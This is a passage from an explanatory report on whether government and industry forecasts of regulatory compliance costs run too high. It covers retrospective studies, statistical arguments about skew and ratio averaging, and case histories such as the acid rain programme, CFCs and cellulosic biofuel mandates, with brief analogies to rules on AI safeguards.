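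These counts can't be added together because the reviews share cases. OMB took nine of its rules from Harrington and colleagues. Fraas and colleagues point out that 13 of OMB's 18 EPA rules came from a single unpublished study, and that only five of the 18 were economically significant. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, found OMB's comparison only slightly less problematic than another report it called "deeply problematic".

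Resources for the Future later commissioned nine new case studies instead of recombining old ones. Morgenstern (2018) reviews them in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*. Across 34 comparisons of forecast and outcome, covering 24 rules, he found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Some of the comparisons concern pollution, illness or land use rather than costs. One study, for example, could not detect any effect from a federal rule meant to prevent salmonella in eggs.

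The cost results in this group vary a good deal. One study found that efficiency standards for five types of household appliance led to lower prices than the Department of Energy had forecast, but Morgenstern notes that the price falls it credits to the standards may have come from unrelated advances in technology. Under the EPA's rule on renewable fuels, by contrast, the prices of the credits that fuel companies use to comply peaked at as much as 1,400 per cent above the agency's cost estimate.

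Fraas and colleagues took a stricter approach in 2021. They began with 52 papers and kept 28 peer-reviewed studies, which covered 13 EPA rules. They graded each study on its data and methods, and assessed what it could establish about how firms complied, what happened to prices, the unit cost and the total cost. Most of the studies provided some evidence on how firms complied. For ten of the 13 rules, firms complied differently from how the EPA had expected.

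The studies had enough evidence to judge total cost for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two, and its forecast for the early years of the third, sulphur dioxide trading, was about right. One of the overestimates was for pulp and paper mills, where capital spending was 55 per cent below forecast, but nobody had later figures for the mills' running costs. For unit costs, four forecasts were probably too high, at least for some of the firms covered, and at least two were probably too low. Fraas and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether EPA rules generally cost more or less than forecast. The journal version, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, uses the same 28 studies and 13 rules.

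The later and more careful reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs than the early ones did. Agencies may have got better at forecasting, or the early result may have been partly due to weak data. Most reviews still counted more overestimates than underestimates, but Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argued that even this imbalance would not prove bias.

### Why most unbiased forecasts can be too high

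The usual test for bias in agencies' forecasts, whether a clear majority were too high, assumes that costs are as likely to fall below their average as above it. Only then would about half of unbiased forecasts be too high and half too low. Simpson thinks this assumption is probably false, because a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive and pull the average up.

Suppose that a rule will affect either 100 or 300 plants and will cost each plant either $1 million or $3 million, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The total could be $100 million, $300 million (in two ways) or $900 million. The average is $400 million, and an agency that wants to be right on average should forecast that figure. That forecast will be too high in three of the four cases and too low by $500 million in the fourth, which balances the other three errors.

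Simpson makes the point with a continuous example, in which the unit cost and the number of units can each take any value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average total is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The total is large only when both numbers are large, which is rare. The chance that it falls below some value *x* is *x*(1 − ln *x*), so an unbiased forecaster, who predicts the average of 0.25, would be too high about 60 per cent of the time.

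Simpson gives two more reasons to expect this lopsidedness, or skew. The first comes from a standard model of a firm that uses purchased materials and emits pollution. A rule that cuts the firm's emissions by a tenth costs it roughly a tenth of the profit its emissions make possible. At the central values Simpson chose, that profit varies with the fourth power of the price of the firm's product. If the price turns out 10 per cent higher than expected, the rule costs 46 per cent more, but if it turns out 10 per cent lower, the rule costs only 34 per cent less. With symmetrical uncertainty about prices and technology, the rule's cost falls below its average in 59 per cent of the model's outcomes. The second reason is innovation. Firms may usually find a cheap way to comply, but an occasional failure to find one is extremely expensive.

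Skew alone can make unbiased forecasts turn out too high more often than too low. In Simpson's smoother example, scored with a 25 per cent band, about half of perfectly unbiased forecasts would count as too high, a third as too low and a sixth as about right. OMB's 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates are less lopsided than that, so they are not evidence of bias. Skew is a less likely explanation for the results in the article by Harrington and colleagues, where 14 forecasts of total cost were too high and three were too low. If skew of this size were the only cause, a split at least that uneven among 17 misses would occur about one time in twenty.

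This calculation is only a rough guide. It treats the rules as a random sample, and Simpson chose his distributions to illustrate the argument, without measuring how skewed the costs of real rules are. If real costs are more skewed than in his example, a 14-to-3 split would be less surprising. But defending the agencies' forecasts as unbiased would require data on very expensive rules, and the reviews contain few of those.

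### Why the average ratio exceeds 1

Simpson objects to another common piece of evidence, the average overstatement ratio, and this objection does not depend on any assumption about skew. In many reviews the ratio is well above 1, which seems to show that the typical forecast was much too high.

Suppose a rule will cost either $50 million or $150 million, with equal probability. The agency forecasts $100 million, which is right on average. If the rule costs $50 million, the ratio of forecast to actual cost is 2. If it costs $150 million, the ratio is about 0.67. The average of the two ratios is 1.33. A researcher who averaged the ratios for many such rules would report that the agency overestimated costs by a third, although its forecasts had no bias.

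The problem comes from dividing by the outcome. The ratio can grow without limit when the outcome is small, but it can't fall below zero however large the outcome is. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, and the problem gets worse as the outcomes spread out. If the same rule could cost either $10 million or $190 million, the forecast of $100 million would still be right on average, but the ratios would be 10 and 0.53, which average about 5.3. Where a rule ends up costing almost nothing, as with benzene, or even saves money, the ratio becomes meaningless.

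Dividing the outcome by the forecast, instead of the forecast by the outcome, avoids this. In the first example, the ratios become 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. So a researcher who has only ratios can invert each one before averaging. If the inverted ratios average well below 1 across a fair sample of rules, that does suggest bias.

The same arithmetic applies to companies' forecasts, which is another reason not to average the ratios that critics of industry quote. Nobody has a complete record of forecasts, but one in which every forecast exceeded the outcome would still be evidence of bias, however the ratios were averaged, because an unbiased forecaster must sometimes be too low.

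### Simpson's own test

Simpson proposed a different test, based on the idea that an unbiased forecast should predict the later figure without any adjustment. He fitted this equation to a set of past rules:

later cost = *a* + *b* × forecast + error

If forecasts are unbiased, the intercept *a* should be 0 and the slope *b* should be 1. A slope below 1 would mean real costs rose by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of forecast cost, so agencies overestimated them.

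He had trouble finding rules to use because the test needs a numerical forecast of total cost and a matching later estimate, and most published cases lack one or the other. Only seven of the 28 rules in Harrington and colleagues' article qualified. He added three from the British study and the eight Dutch ones, for a total of 18, only one of which was an EPA rule.

The slope was 0.948, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.084. The constant *a* was −0.092, with a standard error of 0.132. Both are close to the values that unbiased forecasts would give, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Simpson repeated the test with an adjustment for the larger errors expected on larger rules, and again could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

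This result is weaker evidence of unbiased estimates than it may sound. With 18 rules and that standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13. Leaving aside the small constant, the data are compatible with no bias, but also with agencies overestimating costs by around 30 per cent or underestimating them by around 11 per cent. In the published version of his paper, Simpson warns against treating the result as a strong argument that forecasts are unbiased.

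The sample may also make the agencies' forecasts look better than they usually are. Eight of the 18 rules are the Dutch ones, whose forecasts were unusually good. Simpson suggests that rules with clear figures both before and after may be the ones that governments analysed most carefully. Still, the test seems strong enough to rule out that these agencies typically forecast double the real cost, because a slope of about 0.5 would lie far outside the interval.

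It also shows how far off a single forecast can be. The overstatement ratios in the sample ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, meaning that one rule cost almost five times what the government had predicted and another cost less than a tenth. Forecasts still accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in later costs, but this figure is less impressive than it appears, because the rules differed greatly in size and an agency can tell a very expensive rule from a minor one without getting the cost of either right. Simpson thought the inaccuracy was a more important finding than anything he could say about bias. A rule-setter who reads a single official estimate has good reason to put a wide margin around it, but little reason to adjust it up or down.

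None of this shows that companies' warnings are right on average. Simpson's result concerns only official forecasts. He left the forecasts in Hodges's study out of his test because he took them to be industry's, and he remarked that industry has a powerful incentive to overstate costs.

### The rules that nobody scored

All of these studies, including Simpson's, cover only rules that a government adopted and that someone later chose to examine. Neither step is random.

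Researchers tend to study interesting rules. Morgenstern quotes a warning by the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock that academics may pick regulations with a novel element or a publishable finding. A large forecasting error is easier to publish than a small one. Economists are also fond of market-based rules, which made up eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 working paper but only a tiny fraction of regulation overall. Harrington and colleagues compare this interest to a parent's interest in a child's school results, and note that such rules are also easier to study because permit prices are public. Agencies overestimated the cost of nearly all the market-based rules, so including so many of them makes agencies' overall record look worse.

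A study's scope can also exclude underestimates. One reviewer told Harrington and colleagues that the American rule requiring a third, high-mounted brake light on cars had cost about twice the official forecast. They left it out because their study covered only environmental and workplace rules.

Morgenstern's project planned to solve the problem by examining entire classes of rules, such as every federal standard for toxic air pollutants issued under one section of the Clean Air Act, so that nobody could pick the striking cases. The data were not good enough, so the organisers invited proposals and chose among them partly for originality. Hahn and Tetlock had warned about more or less this practice.

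The other gap is harder to fill, because nobody can check the forecast for a rule that no government issued, a point Simpson credits to OMB. This could hide overestimates. Suppose ten possible rules would each cost $100 million, and an agency with unbiased but inaccurate forecasts predicts $50 million for five of them and $150 million for the others. If it adopts only the rules it expects to cost less than $120 million, the record will contain five underestimates and no overestimates. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar effect in government procurement, where planners use cost estimates to choose the components of a project and so tend to pick components whose costs were underestimated. Harrington and colleagues see no reason why the effect should not also occur in regulation. Agencies may therefore have overestimated costs more often than the studies suggest, with the worst cases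 among the rules they abandoned.

The missing cases may bias the evidence in the opposite direction for claims that a rule is impossible to meet. When a company says it can't meet a limit and the regulator believes it, the regulator usually drops or relaxes the limit, and nobody learns whether the company was right. Researchers can mostly check only the claims that regulators found least convincing, because those rules went ahead anyway, as with vinyl chloride. If regulators have any skill at telling good claims from bad ones, the claims they rejected were wrong more often than industry's claims as a whole. A rule-setter who relies on the famous claims that proved wrong would then be too quick to dismiss the next one.

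## Why do cost forecasts come out too high?

A forecast can be double the real cost without anyone having lied. Harrington and colleagues give several reasons why forecasts run high even when companies and regulators are honest. Some companies probably also exaggerate on purpose. The difference matters to rule-setters because more engineering work usually reduces an honest error, but a company that benefits from a high figure has little reason to do that work or publish the result.

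### Errors that need no deceit

A company has little reason to spend money working out the cost of a proposed rule, since the rule may change or never take effect. Its analyst may quote the price of equipment already on the market, and engineers look for something cheaper once the rule is final. In the 1970s, officials setting a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle worked from an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers took steps to protect their herds and had to destroy only three. An estimate based on existing equipment doesn't mislead anyone if the company says what it priced, but it does if the company knows of a cheaper method and presents the price of existing equipment as the lowest possible cost.

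Forecasters also tend to leave out innovation, partly because agencies often have to identify a method that already works, and partly because nobody knows how fast costs will fall. The Office of Technology Assessment listed difficulty in judging leading-edge technology as one of the two main weaknesses in OSHA's analysis. After OSHA issued its cotton-dust rule, textile companies modernised their mills to compete with foreign producers, which also made dust cheaper to control. They had not yet planned this investment when OSHA made its forecast, so they probably weren't concealing it. The modernisation helps explain why the rule cost about a third of what OSHA had forecast.

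Some forecasts are high because the forecaster is estimating a maximum. The EPA office that wrote water-pollution rules for industry routinely tried to give an upper bound, since a figure that proved too low could weaken a rule in court. Forecasts for many other rules are biased upward in a similar way. The agency estimates the cost of one technology that meets the limit, but companies can use any method and will choose that technology only if nothing cheaper works. No one has misled the agency in these cases, but a legislator who mistakes the maximum for a best guess will overestimate the likely cost.

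Companies also tend to correct an agency's errors only when they make a forecast too low. When OSHA regulated formaldehyde in 1987, it expected metal foundries to spend $11.4 million a year, but they spent about $6 million. OSHA had overlooked low-formaldehyde substitutes that were already available. Harrington and colleagues think someone would probably have caught the mistake if it had made the forecast too low. Suppose half of an agency's draft forecasts are $50 million too high and half are $50 million too low. If companies get all the low ones corrected and leave the high ones alone, the published forecasts will be $25 million too high on average, even though everything the companies said was true.

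Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without redoing the forecast. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Morgenstern and Landy, which found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all twelve rules it examined. The EPA can also relax a rule after it takes effect. When it banned the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986, it expected peanut farmers to lose about $70 million in the first year. It then let farmers in several states use paraquat, a more cost-effective weedkiller, and the farmers ended up saving about $400,000 a year, though paraquat does environmental damage of its own. The $70 million forecast was for a ban without this exemption. A company that lobbies for such a change isn't deceiving anyone, but its original forecast should not be compared with the cost of the weaker rule.

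Incomplete compliance can also make a forecast look too high, as it did with OSHA's 1978 rule on workplace lead. OSHA had expected employers to spend $150 million on equipment, but by 1994 they had spent only $20 million, and lead levels in their plants' air still exceeded the limit. Harrington and colleagues suggest that firms may avoid installing a control because it is expensive. An employer's warning that full compliance would be very expensive may therefore have been right, and low spending disproves it only if the employer also met the limit.

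These causes do not all push forecasts upwards. Fraas and colleagues sorted the explanations in the literature into six groups and judged which way each was likely to push forecasts. Neglecting innovation mainly makes forecasts too high, while leaving out certain costs, such as short-term adjustment, mainly makes them too low. The other four, which include errors about the baseline and about compliance, can push either way. Because costs are skewed, as Simpson points out, some of the overestimates would occur even if forecasters made none of these mistakes.

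### Who deserves the credit for cheap sulphur dioxide cuts?

Critics of industry forecasts cite the American acid rain programme more than any other case. In 1990 Congress set out to cut power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions to about half their 1980 level. It gave power companies permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, which they could use, sell or save. The 110 dirtiest plants joined in 1995 and nearly all the others in 2000. In March 1997 the EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, said that industry had at first projected a permit price of $1,500 and that permits were selling for less than $100. By January 1999 the price had risen to about $150, a tenth of the forecast.

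That comparison greatly exaggerates the error. Burtraw (1998), in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits of the U.S. Acid Rain*, describes one early study that predicted costs above $1,500 a ton if the permit market worked badly, but $742 to $1,032, in 1995 dollars, if it worked well. Smith, Platt and Ellerman, in *The cost of reducing utility S02 emissions*, deny that the initial estimates for the programme exceeded $1,000. Burtraw considers the most useful benchmark to be a forecast that the consulting firm ICF made for the EPA before Congress voted. It put the cost of removing the last and most expensive ton at $579 to $760 once the programme was fully in force.

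The two figures are also for different years. ICF's was for about 2010, when the limit would be hardest to meet, while Browner quoted a price from 1997. Because companies could save permits, the 1997 price reflected what a permit would be worth years later, discounted for the wait. Burtraw calculated that a cost of $291 a ton in 2010 was consistent with a price of about $95 in 1997. The actual price that year was mostly between $100 and $110.

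The $291 is itself a projection, from the model in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000). ICF's forecast was 2 to 2.6 times as high, which is a large error but far from tenfold. ICF's forecast for the programme's early years had hardly any error. It predicted a total cost of $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies estimated the 1995 cost at $726 million and $832 million.

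Several developments lowered the long-run cost, and the permit market was not the most important of them. The table shows how much each contributed. Scrubbers remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust gases.

| Source of savings | What changed | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper coal, especially low-sulphur coal, helped by railway deregulation | Rail rates from the coalfields of Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993 | About $200 of a $250 fall in the cost of removing an extra ton by switching coal, 1985–95 |
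| Coal blending and other technical progress | Some plants could burn a mix with 40 per cent low-sulphur coal, when forecasters had expected 5 per cent | About $50 of the same fall |
| Better scrubbers | They removed about 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, against a forecast of 80–85 per cent | Scrubbing cost about half what the EPA had expected |
| Permit trading | Plants with high costs could pay others to cut more | No saving in 1995; at least $200 million in 2002 |

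The first two rows come mainly from Carlson and colleagues, who estimated what it cost plants to switch to cleaner coal and how that cost changed with fuel prices and technology. Much of the improvement was unrelated to the 1990 law. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1976 and 1980, and the plants' emissions were already falling before the programme began. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012), Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to railway deregulation and the rest to the programme.

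Trading itself saved less than its supporters had predicted. In 1995 companies spent an estimated $832 million, slightly more than the $802 million it would have cost to hold every plant to the same emission rate. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, found a saving of about $200 million in 2002, which they regard as a lower bound. Carlson and colleagues had forecast savings of $784 million a year for the later phase.

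The law's flexibility mattered more. A company could buy cleaner coal, install a scrubber or buy permits, so mines, railways and scrubber manufacturers had to compete for its business. A law that required scrubbers would have kept many companies from using the cheap coal. Carlson and colleagues estimated that forcing plants to install scrubbers would eventually have cost almost $1.6 billion a year more than efficient trading. They also acknowledge that the programme may have sped up the changes in coal prices and technology, so nobody can say exactly how much the law itself lowered costs.

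The industry's forecasts for two earlier bills are better evidence of exaggeration than the $1,500 figure, because government analysts estimated the costs of the same bills at about the same time. For a 1983 bill that would have required scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, an industry study predicted $11.5 billion a year and the Office of Technology Assessment predicted $7.9 billion. For a more flexible bill in 1986, the industry predicted $7.5 billion, while two government studies gave ranges of $3.4 billion to $4.3 billion and $3.5 billion to $6.2 billion. Neither side knew how cheap coal would become, so the unexpected fall in coal prices cannot by itself explain why the industry's figures were higher.

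But the gap does not prove deceit. The industry's 1986 study predicted that demand for low-sulphur coal would push up its price, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. *The 1990 Clean Air Act and the implicit price of sulfur* found that, in contracts signed or renegotiated after the law passed, plants in the programme's first phase paid a premium for cleaner coal equivalent to about $50 per ton of sulphur dioxide. That was much closer to the later permit price than industry experts' calculations were, so power companies' coal buyers may have known something the experts did not. But because these contracts came after Congress had voted, they can't show what companies knew while lobbying.

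### CFCs and the effect of delay

Forecasters also overestimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, and the timing of their forecasts helps to explain why. RAND published one in May 1986, 16 months before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the EPA published another in August 1988. James Hammitt later compared both with what happened. He used the market price of CFCs to measure the cost of the restrictions, because a user who gives up CFCs at $7 a kilogram must have found a way to do without them for less.

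Harrington and colleagues report that RAND's forecast was too high overall but accurate for CFC-113, which manufacturers used mainly as a solvent. This fits the explanation that RAND had missed new chemicals. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of CFC-12. Other new compounds replaced CFC-11 in foam-making. Users of CFC-113 relied less on new compounds and more on switching to other solvents or changing their processes to use less.

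Much of this innovation took place between the two forecasts, while officials were developing the rule. Harrington and colleagues conclude that delaying a rule can make an industry's forecast look more exaggerated than it was. Suppose an industry protests that a rule will bankrupt companies, and the government postpones it. Engineers use the extra time to find cheaper methods, and the rule costs little when it takes effect. Critics then call the protest a false alarm, although the rule might have cost nearly as much as the industry said if it had taken effect immediately.

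The EPA's 1988 forecast, part of which was too low, also supports this argument. Hammitt thought the underestimate arose partly because governments sped up the phase-out, so companies had to cut their use before the cheaper substitutes were ready. Extra time does not always keep costs below the forecast, though. A programme to test and repair polluting cars started well after its 1992 deadline and still cost slightly more per car than forecast.

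Anyone judging an old warning needs to know which deadline the company was objecting to. A company that says it can't comply by next year may be right even if it complies easily three years later. In the CFC case, much of the delay came from negotiating a treaty and writing the rule, so the extra time can't all be attributed to industry protest.

### What a regulator can learn from cheap talk

In deliberate exaggeration, by contrast, the company knows more than it admits. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants something different, when the speaker faces no penalty for lying and the listener can't check the claims. They found that such claims can still be informative, but only if they are vague.

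Suppose a rule could cost a firm anything from nothing to $100 million, with every figure equally likely, and only the firm knows the true cost. The regulator wants to base its decision on that cost, but the firm wants it to use a figure $10 million higher, which would produce a somewhat weaker rule. If the regulator believed any exact figure the firm reported, the firm would add $10 million to the true cost, so the regulator cannot take exact figures at face value.

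The firm can still credibly tell the regulator roughly what its cost is. It says "low" if the cost is below $30 million and "high" if it is above. The regulator then assumes the average of each range, which is $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". A firm whose true cost is $30 million would like the regulator to assume $40 million. Both averages are $25 million away from that, so the firm does equally well with either answer. Firms with lower costs prefer to say "low", and firms with higher costs prefer to say "high", so neither has a reason to lie. If the firm instead wanted the regulator to assume $25 million or more above the true cost, the regulator would learn nothing from its answer and would always assume $50 million.

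The regulator in this model is right on average, because it knows the firm's motive and allows for it. Exaggeration benefits the firm only when someone takes the figure literally, as a legislator or journalist might. The model also suggests that an admission of low cost is more informative than a complaint of high cost, because "low" narrows the cost to a $30 million range, while "high" leaves a $70 million range. A firm whose cost really is $95 million suffers most, because it cannot distinguish itself from one whose cost is $35 million.

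### When companies gain by understating costs

The economist Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that companies' incentive to overstate compliance costs to a regulator depends on the form of the rule. Companies gain by overstating their costs if the agency issues tradable permits, but by understating them if it charges a fee for each ton of pollution.

Suppose an industry emits 120 tons of pollution. Cleaning up the first ton costs $1, the second $2, and so on. Harm rises in the same way, so the first ton emitted does $1 of harm and the second $2. The best result is to clean up 60 tons and emit 60. The agency knows the harm but must ask the industry what cleanup costs. It believes the answer and sets either a fee or a number of free permits, and the industry then does whatever is cheapest. The totals are calculated as if tons were divisible.

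| Cost the industry reports | Fee per ton | Industry's total cost under the fee | Free permits issued | Industry's total cost under permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true cost | $40 | $4,000 | 40 | $3,200 |
| The true cost | $60 | $5,400 | 60 | $1,800 |
| Double the true cost | $80 | $6,400 | 80 | $800 |

Under the fee, an industry that reports half its true cost persuades the agency that $40 a ton will bring large cuts. It then cleans up only 40 tons, for $800, and pays $3,200 in fees on the 80 tons it still emits. Under permits, an industry that reports double its true cost persuades the agency that deep cuts are too expensive, so the agency issues 80 permits instead of 60.

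Kwerel also designed a scheme that rewards honest reporting. The agency sells the permits in a competitive market and promises to buy back unused ones at the fee that the reported costs imply. With the numbers above, an honest report would cost the industry $5,400, while reporting half or double the true cost would cost it $6,400.

Conventional pollution limits give companies the same incentive to overstate costs as permits do, because an agency that believes cleanup is expensive will set a looser limit. A law that requires AI developers to adopt a particular safeguard also creates this incentive if legislators rely partly on the developers' own figures to decide how strict to make it. Most of the rules in the historical record set limits, which is one reason to expect industry's forecasts to be too high.

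Kwerel treats an industry as if it had a single interest, but companies compete. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large manufacturer's cost per unit and $4 to its smaller rivals'. If the rivals raise their prices and the market price goes up by $3, the large manufacturer makes $2 more on every unit it sells. It would have good reason to support the rule and call it affordable.

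The chemical company du Pont may have been in this position over CFCs. It made them, but it also owned patents on several promising substitutes, so a phase-out could have increased its market share. Harrington and colleagues offer this only as a possible example, and they note that early forecasts of the phase-out's cost were still too high. But RAND made those forecasts, so they don't show what du Pont was telling regulators.

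Officials promoting public works can have the same motive. Robert Moses, who ran New York's large building projects for decades, is said to have routinely understated their cost to get them approved, then raised his estimates several-fold once construction had begun. An AI developer that already has an expensive safeguard might understate its cost if a law would force competitors to adopt it, so a rule-setter should not assume that every company's figure is too high.

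## Where does the historical pattern fail?

Companies that call a requirement impossible are sometimes right, and rules sometimes cost several times what the government forecast. Regulators usually drop a requirement they believe is impossible, but a few such requirements have become law anyway.

### A fuel that nobody could make in quantity

In 2007 Congress ordered companies that refine or import motor fuel for the American market to buy cellulosic biofuel, which is made from switchgrass, farm waste and similar plant material. Nobody yet produced it on a commercial scale. The law required 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012, rising to 16 billion in 2022.

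Producers made almost none of the fuel these targets required. Coleman (2017), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, puts production in 2012 at zero. Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013) gives 22,000 gallons, still only about one gallon for every 20,000 the law required. Coleman also cites an official projection of 327 million gallons for 2022, about 2 per cent of that year's requirement.

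Congress had allowed for a shortfall. Each November the EPA had to project the next year's production, using an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. If the projection was below the amount in the law, the EPA had to lower the requirement to the projected amount. The table gives the figures in millions of gallons. The amounts in the law are for ethanol or its equivalent, so their units differ slightly from those of the other figures.

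| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in the law | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA projection | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Production | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.02 |

The EPA therefore cut the 2012 requirement by about 98 per cent but still told refiners to buy far more fuel than existed. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, complained that refiners had to buy credits for "phantom gallons", and it sued.

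The American Petroleum Institute won on this point in January 2013. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Williams (2013) wrote for a federal appeals court that the EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". The agency had said openly that it was weighing the uncertainty about production against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry". It had also relied on the start-up dates that plant owners gave it, while the EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year. The owners had predicted significant production for 2011 and made none, and after two years without any fuel the EPA raised its projection.

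Oil companies often told the EPA that its requirements were infeasible, and biofuel companies disagreed. Both had money at stake, since the oil companies did not want to buy biofuel and the biofuel companies wanted a guaranteed market for it. On cellulosic fuel, the oil companies were right. Regulators should therefore be as wary of feasibility claims from companies that hope to sell the solution as they are of infeasibility claims from companies that would have to comply. In AI, the sellers would include companies that offer audits or safety tools.

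The court still allowed an agency to set a technology-forcing rule if it identifies the main steps needed to develop the technology and gives plausible reasons to think the industry can complete them in time. It had upheld such a rule for diesel engines in 2002. But the earlier rules had put pressure on companies with the relevant expertise, whereas refiners knew little about making cellulosic fuel and could do almost nothing to increase its supply. Williams described the EPA as telling the fuel's producers that if they failed, it would fine their customers, the refiners.

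The oil industry lost its other argument, that the EPA should also have lowered the law's larger requirement for "advanced" biofuels as a whole. The EPA expected imported sugarcane ethanol and American biodiesel to make up for the missing 490 million gallons, and the court accepted this. Companies already knew how to make those fuels, and American biodiesel plants could produce 2.4 billion gallons a year. To the extent that expected production was low, the court thought the reason was a lack of buyers, which a mandate tends to fix. But nobody had shown that they could make cellulosic fuel in quantity, and a guaranteed buyer doesn't solve that problem. Congress could have asked in 2007 which of these two problems was holding production back.

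The programme also ran into an obstacle that was harder to foresee. Congress had set its fuel requirements in gallons when officials expected petrol consumption to keep growing, but growth stopped with the financial crisis of 2008. Carmakers had not designed ordinary cars to run on petrol containing more than 10 per cent ethanol, which limited sales to about 15 billion gallons of ethanol a year. Coleman reports that meeting the 2022 target would have required petrol to be 25 per cent ethanol. For 2014, the EPA proposed 15.21 billion gallons of renewable fuel instead of the 18.15 billion in the law. The overall requirement became unworkable because it was a fixed quantity in a market that had stopped growing, even though companies knew how to make corn ethanol.

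### Smelters that waited for new technology

In November 1978 OSHA cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. The rule was especially hard on secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old car batteries. The Office of Technology Assessment reported wide agreement that ordinary measures, such as better ventilation and enclosed machinery, could greatly reduce exposure. It also reported good evidence that most smelters could reach 100 that way, but whether they could reach 50 was controversial.

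To get from 100 to 50, OSHA counted on companies to use the ordinary measures aggressively, rebuild plants and eventually adopt new technology. It had in mind a smelting process that a company called Bergsoe was then introducing and, for the longer term, hydrometallurgy, which extracts metal with chemical solutions instead of a furnace. OSHA gave the smelters five years.

Neither technology spread. The only American secondary smelter that used the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and in 1994 hydrometallurgy was still "on the horizon". Companies built a good deal of new smelting capacity after the mid-1980s, but all of it used conventional technology. In 1994 most plants still exceeded the old limit of 200, and at the rate they were improving they would need decades to reach 50.

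This does not prove that a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter was physically impossible. The price of lead fell sharply after 1979 and took most of a decade to recover, so smelters had less money to invest than OSHA had expected. Many small smelters closed, as they also had to pay for new EPA requirements. OSHA's enforcement was also limited. The Office of Technology Assessment says that capable analysts disagree widely about the lessons of the case.

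Even so, OSHA knew about two of the problems in 1978. The last part of the reduction depended on processes that were new or still under development, and OSHA acknowledged that most smelters could pass little of the cost on to their customers. PVC makers, by contrast, could meet the vinyl chloride limit mostly with familiar measures and could raise their prices.

In 1980 a federal appeals court also reviewed the evidence and upheld OSHA's finding that secondary smelters could meet the standard, although the judges were badly split. A court in such a case asks whether the agency had good enough reasons for its prediction, so its approval doesn't guarantee that the prediction will come true.

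The standard still did a lot of good. Workers' blood lead levels fell appreciably. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this to somewhat cleaner air in the plants, better hygiene and a general decline in environmental lead. The Synergist's *Getting the Lead Out* (2016) says that, despite its shortcomings, the standard brought "nearly revolutionary improvements" for workers in lead industries. One reason is that OSHA had not relied on the new technology alone. Until a plant could meet the limit, it had to use every feasible control and give workers respirators to make up the difference.

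### Impossible until when?

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board told large carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. Collantes's *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* gives the original schedule as 2 per cent of each large company's new cars in the state from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003.

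The California Air Resources Board changed the rule in 1996 and again in 1998 to give carmakers more flexibility. In 2000 it voted unanimously to keep the mandate, but its *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* lists concerns that few zero-emission cars were available, that they cost too much, and that demand was uncertain. That year the state began offering rebates of up to $9,000 for buying or leasing one. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported that the board had then halved the requirement for 2003, to 2 per cent of sales. The magazine took this as an apparent admission that batteries were still too expensive and did not perform well enough. The board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the revised requirement at 4,450 to 15,450 vehicles, starting in 2003.

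General Motors showed that carmakers could build electric cars, and Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that the mandate may even have prompted the company's pioneering EV1. But the technology advanced more slowly than regulators had expected in 1990, and a mandate on carmakers could not make drivers buy the cars. Battery price and range, which anyone could have tracked from 1990 onwards, would have been a good early indicator of whether the schedule was realistic.

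Someone who said in 1990 that electric cars could not make up a tenth of sales by 2003 would have been right, though it would have been wrong to say they never could. California could deal with this because the board reviewed the programme every two years and could compare the schedule with the state of the technology.

A smaller OSHA case is similar. In 1984 the agency limited hospital workers' exposure to the sterilising gas ethylene oxide to 1 part per million (ppm). Some participants wanted a limit of about 0.1 ppm, but OSHA refused because no acceptably reliable method could measure exposures below 1 ppm. The Office of Technology Assessment agrees that this was true at the time. Concern about the gas then encouraged companies to develop better instruments, which soon largely solved the measurement problem. OSHA was right to accept the claim in 1984, but the stricter limit deserved another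 look a few years later. A rule-setter who accepts that a safeguard is impossible today can set a date to reconsider it.

### When the bill was higher than the forecast

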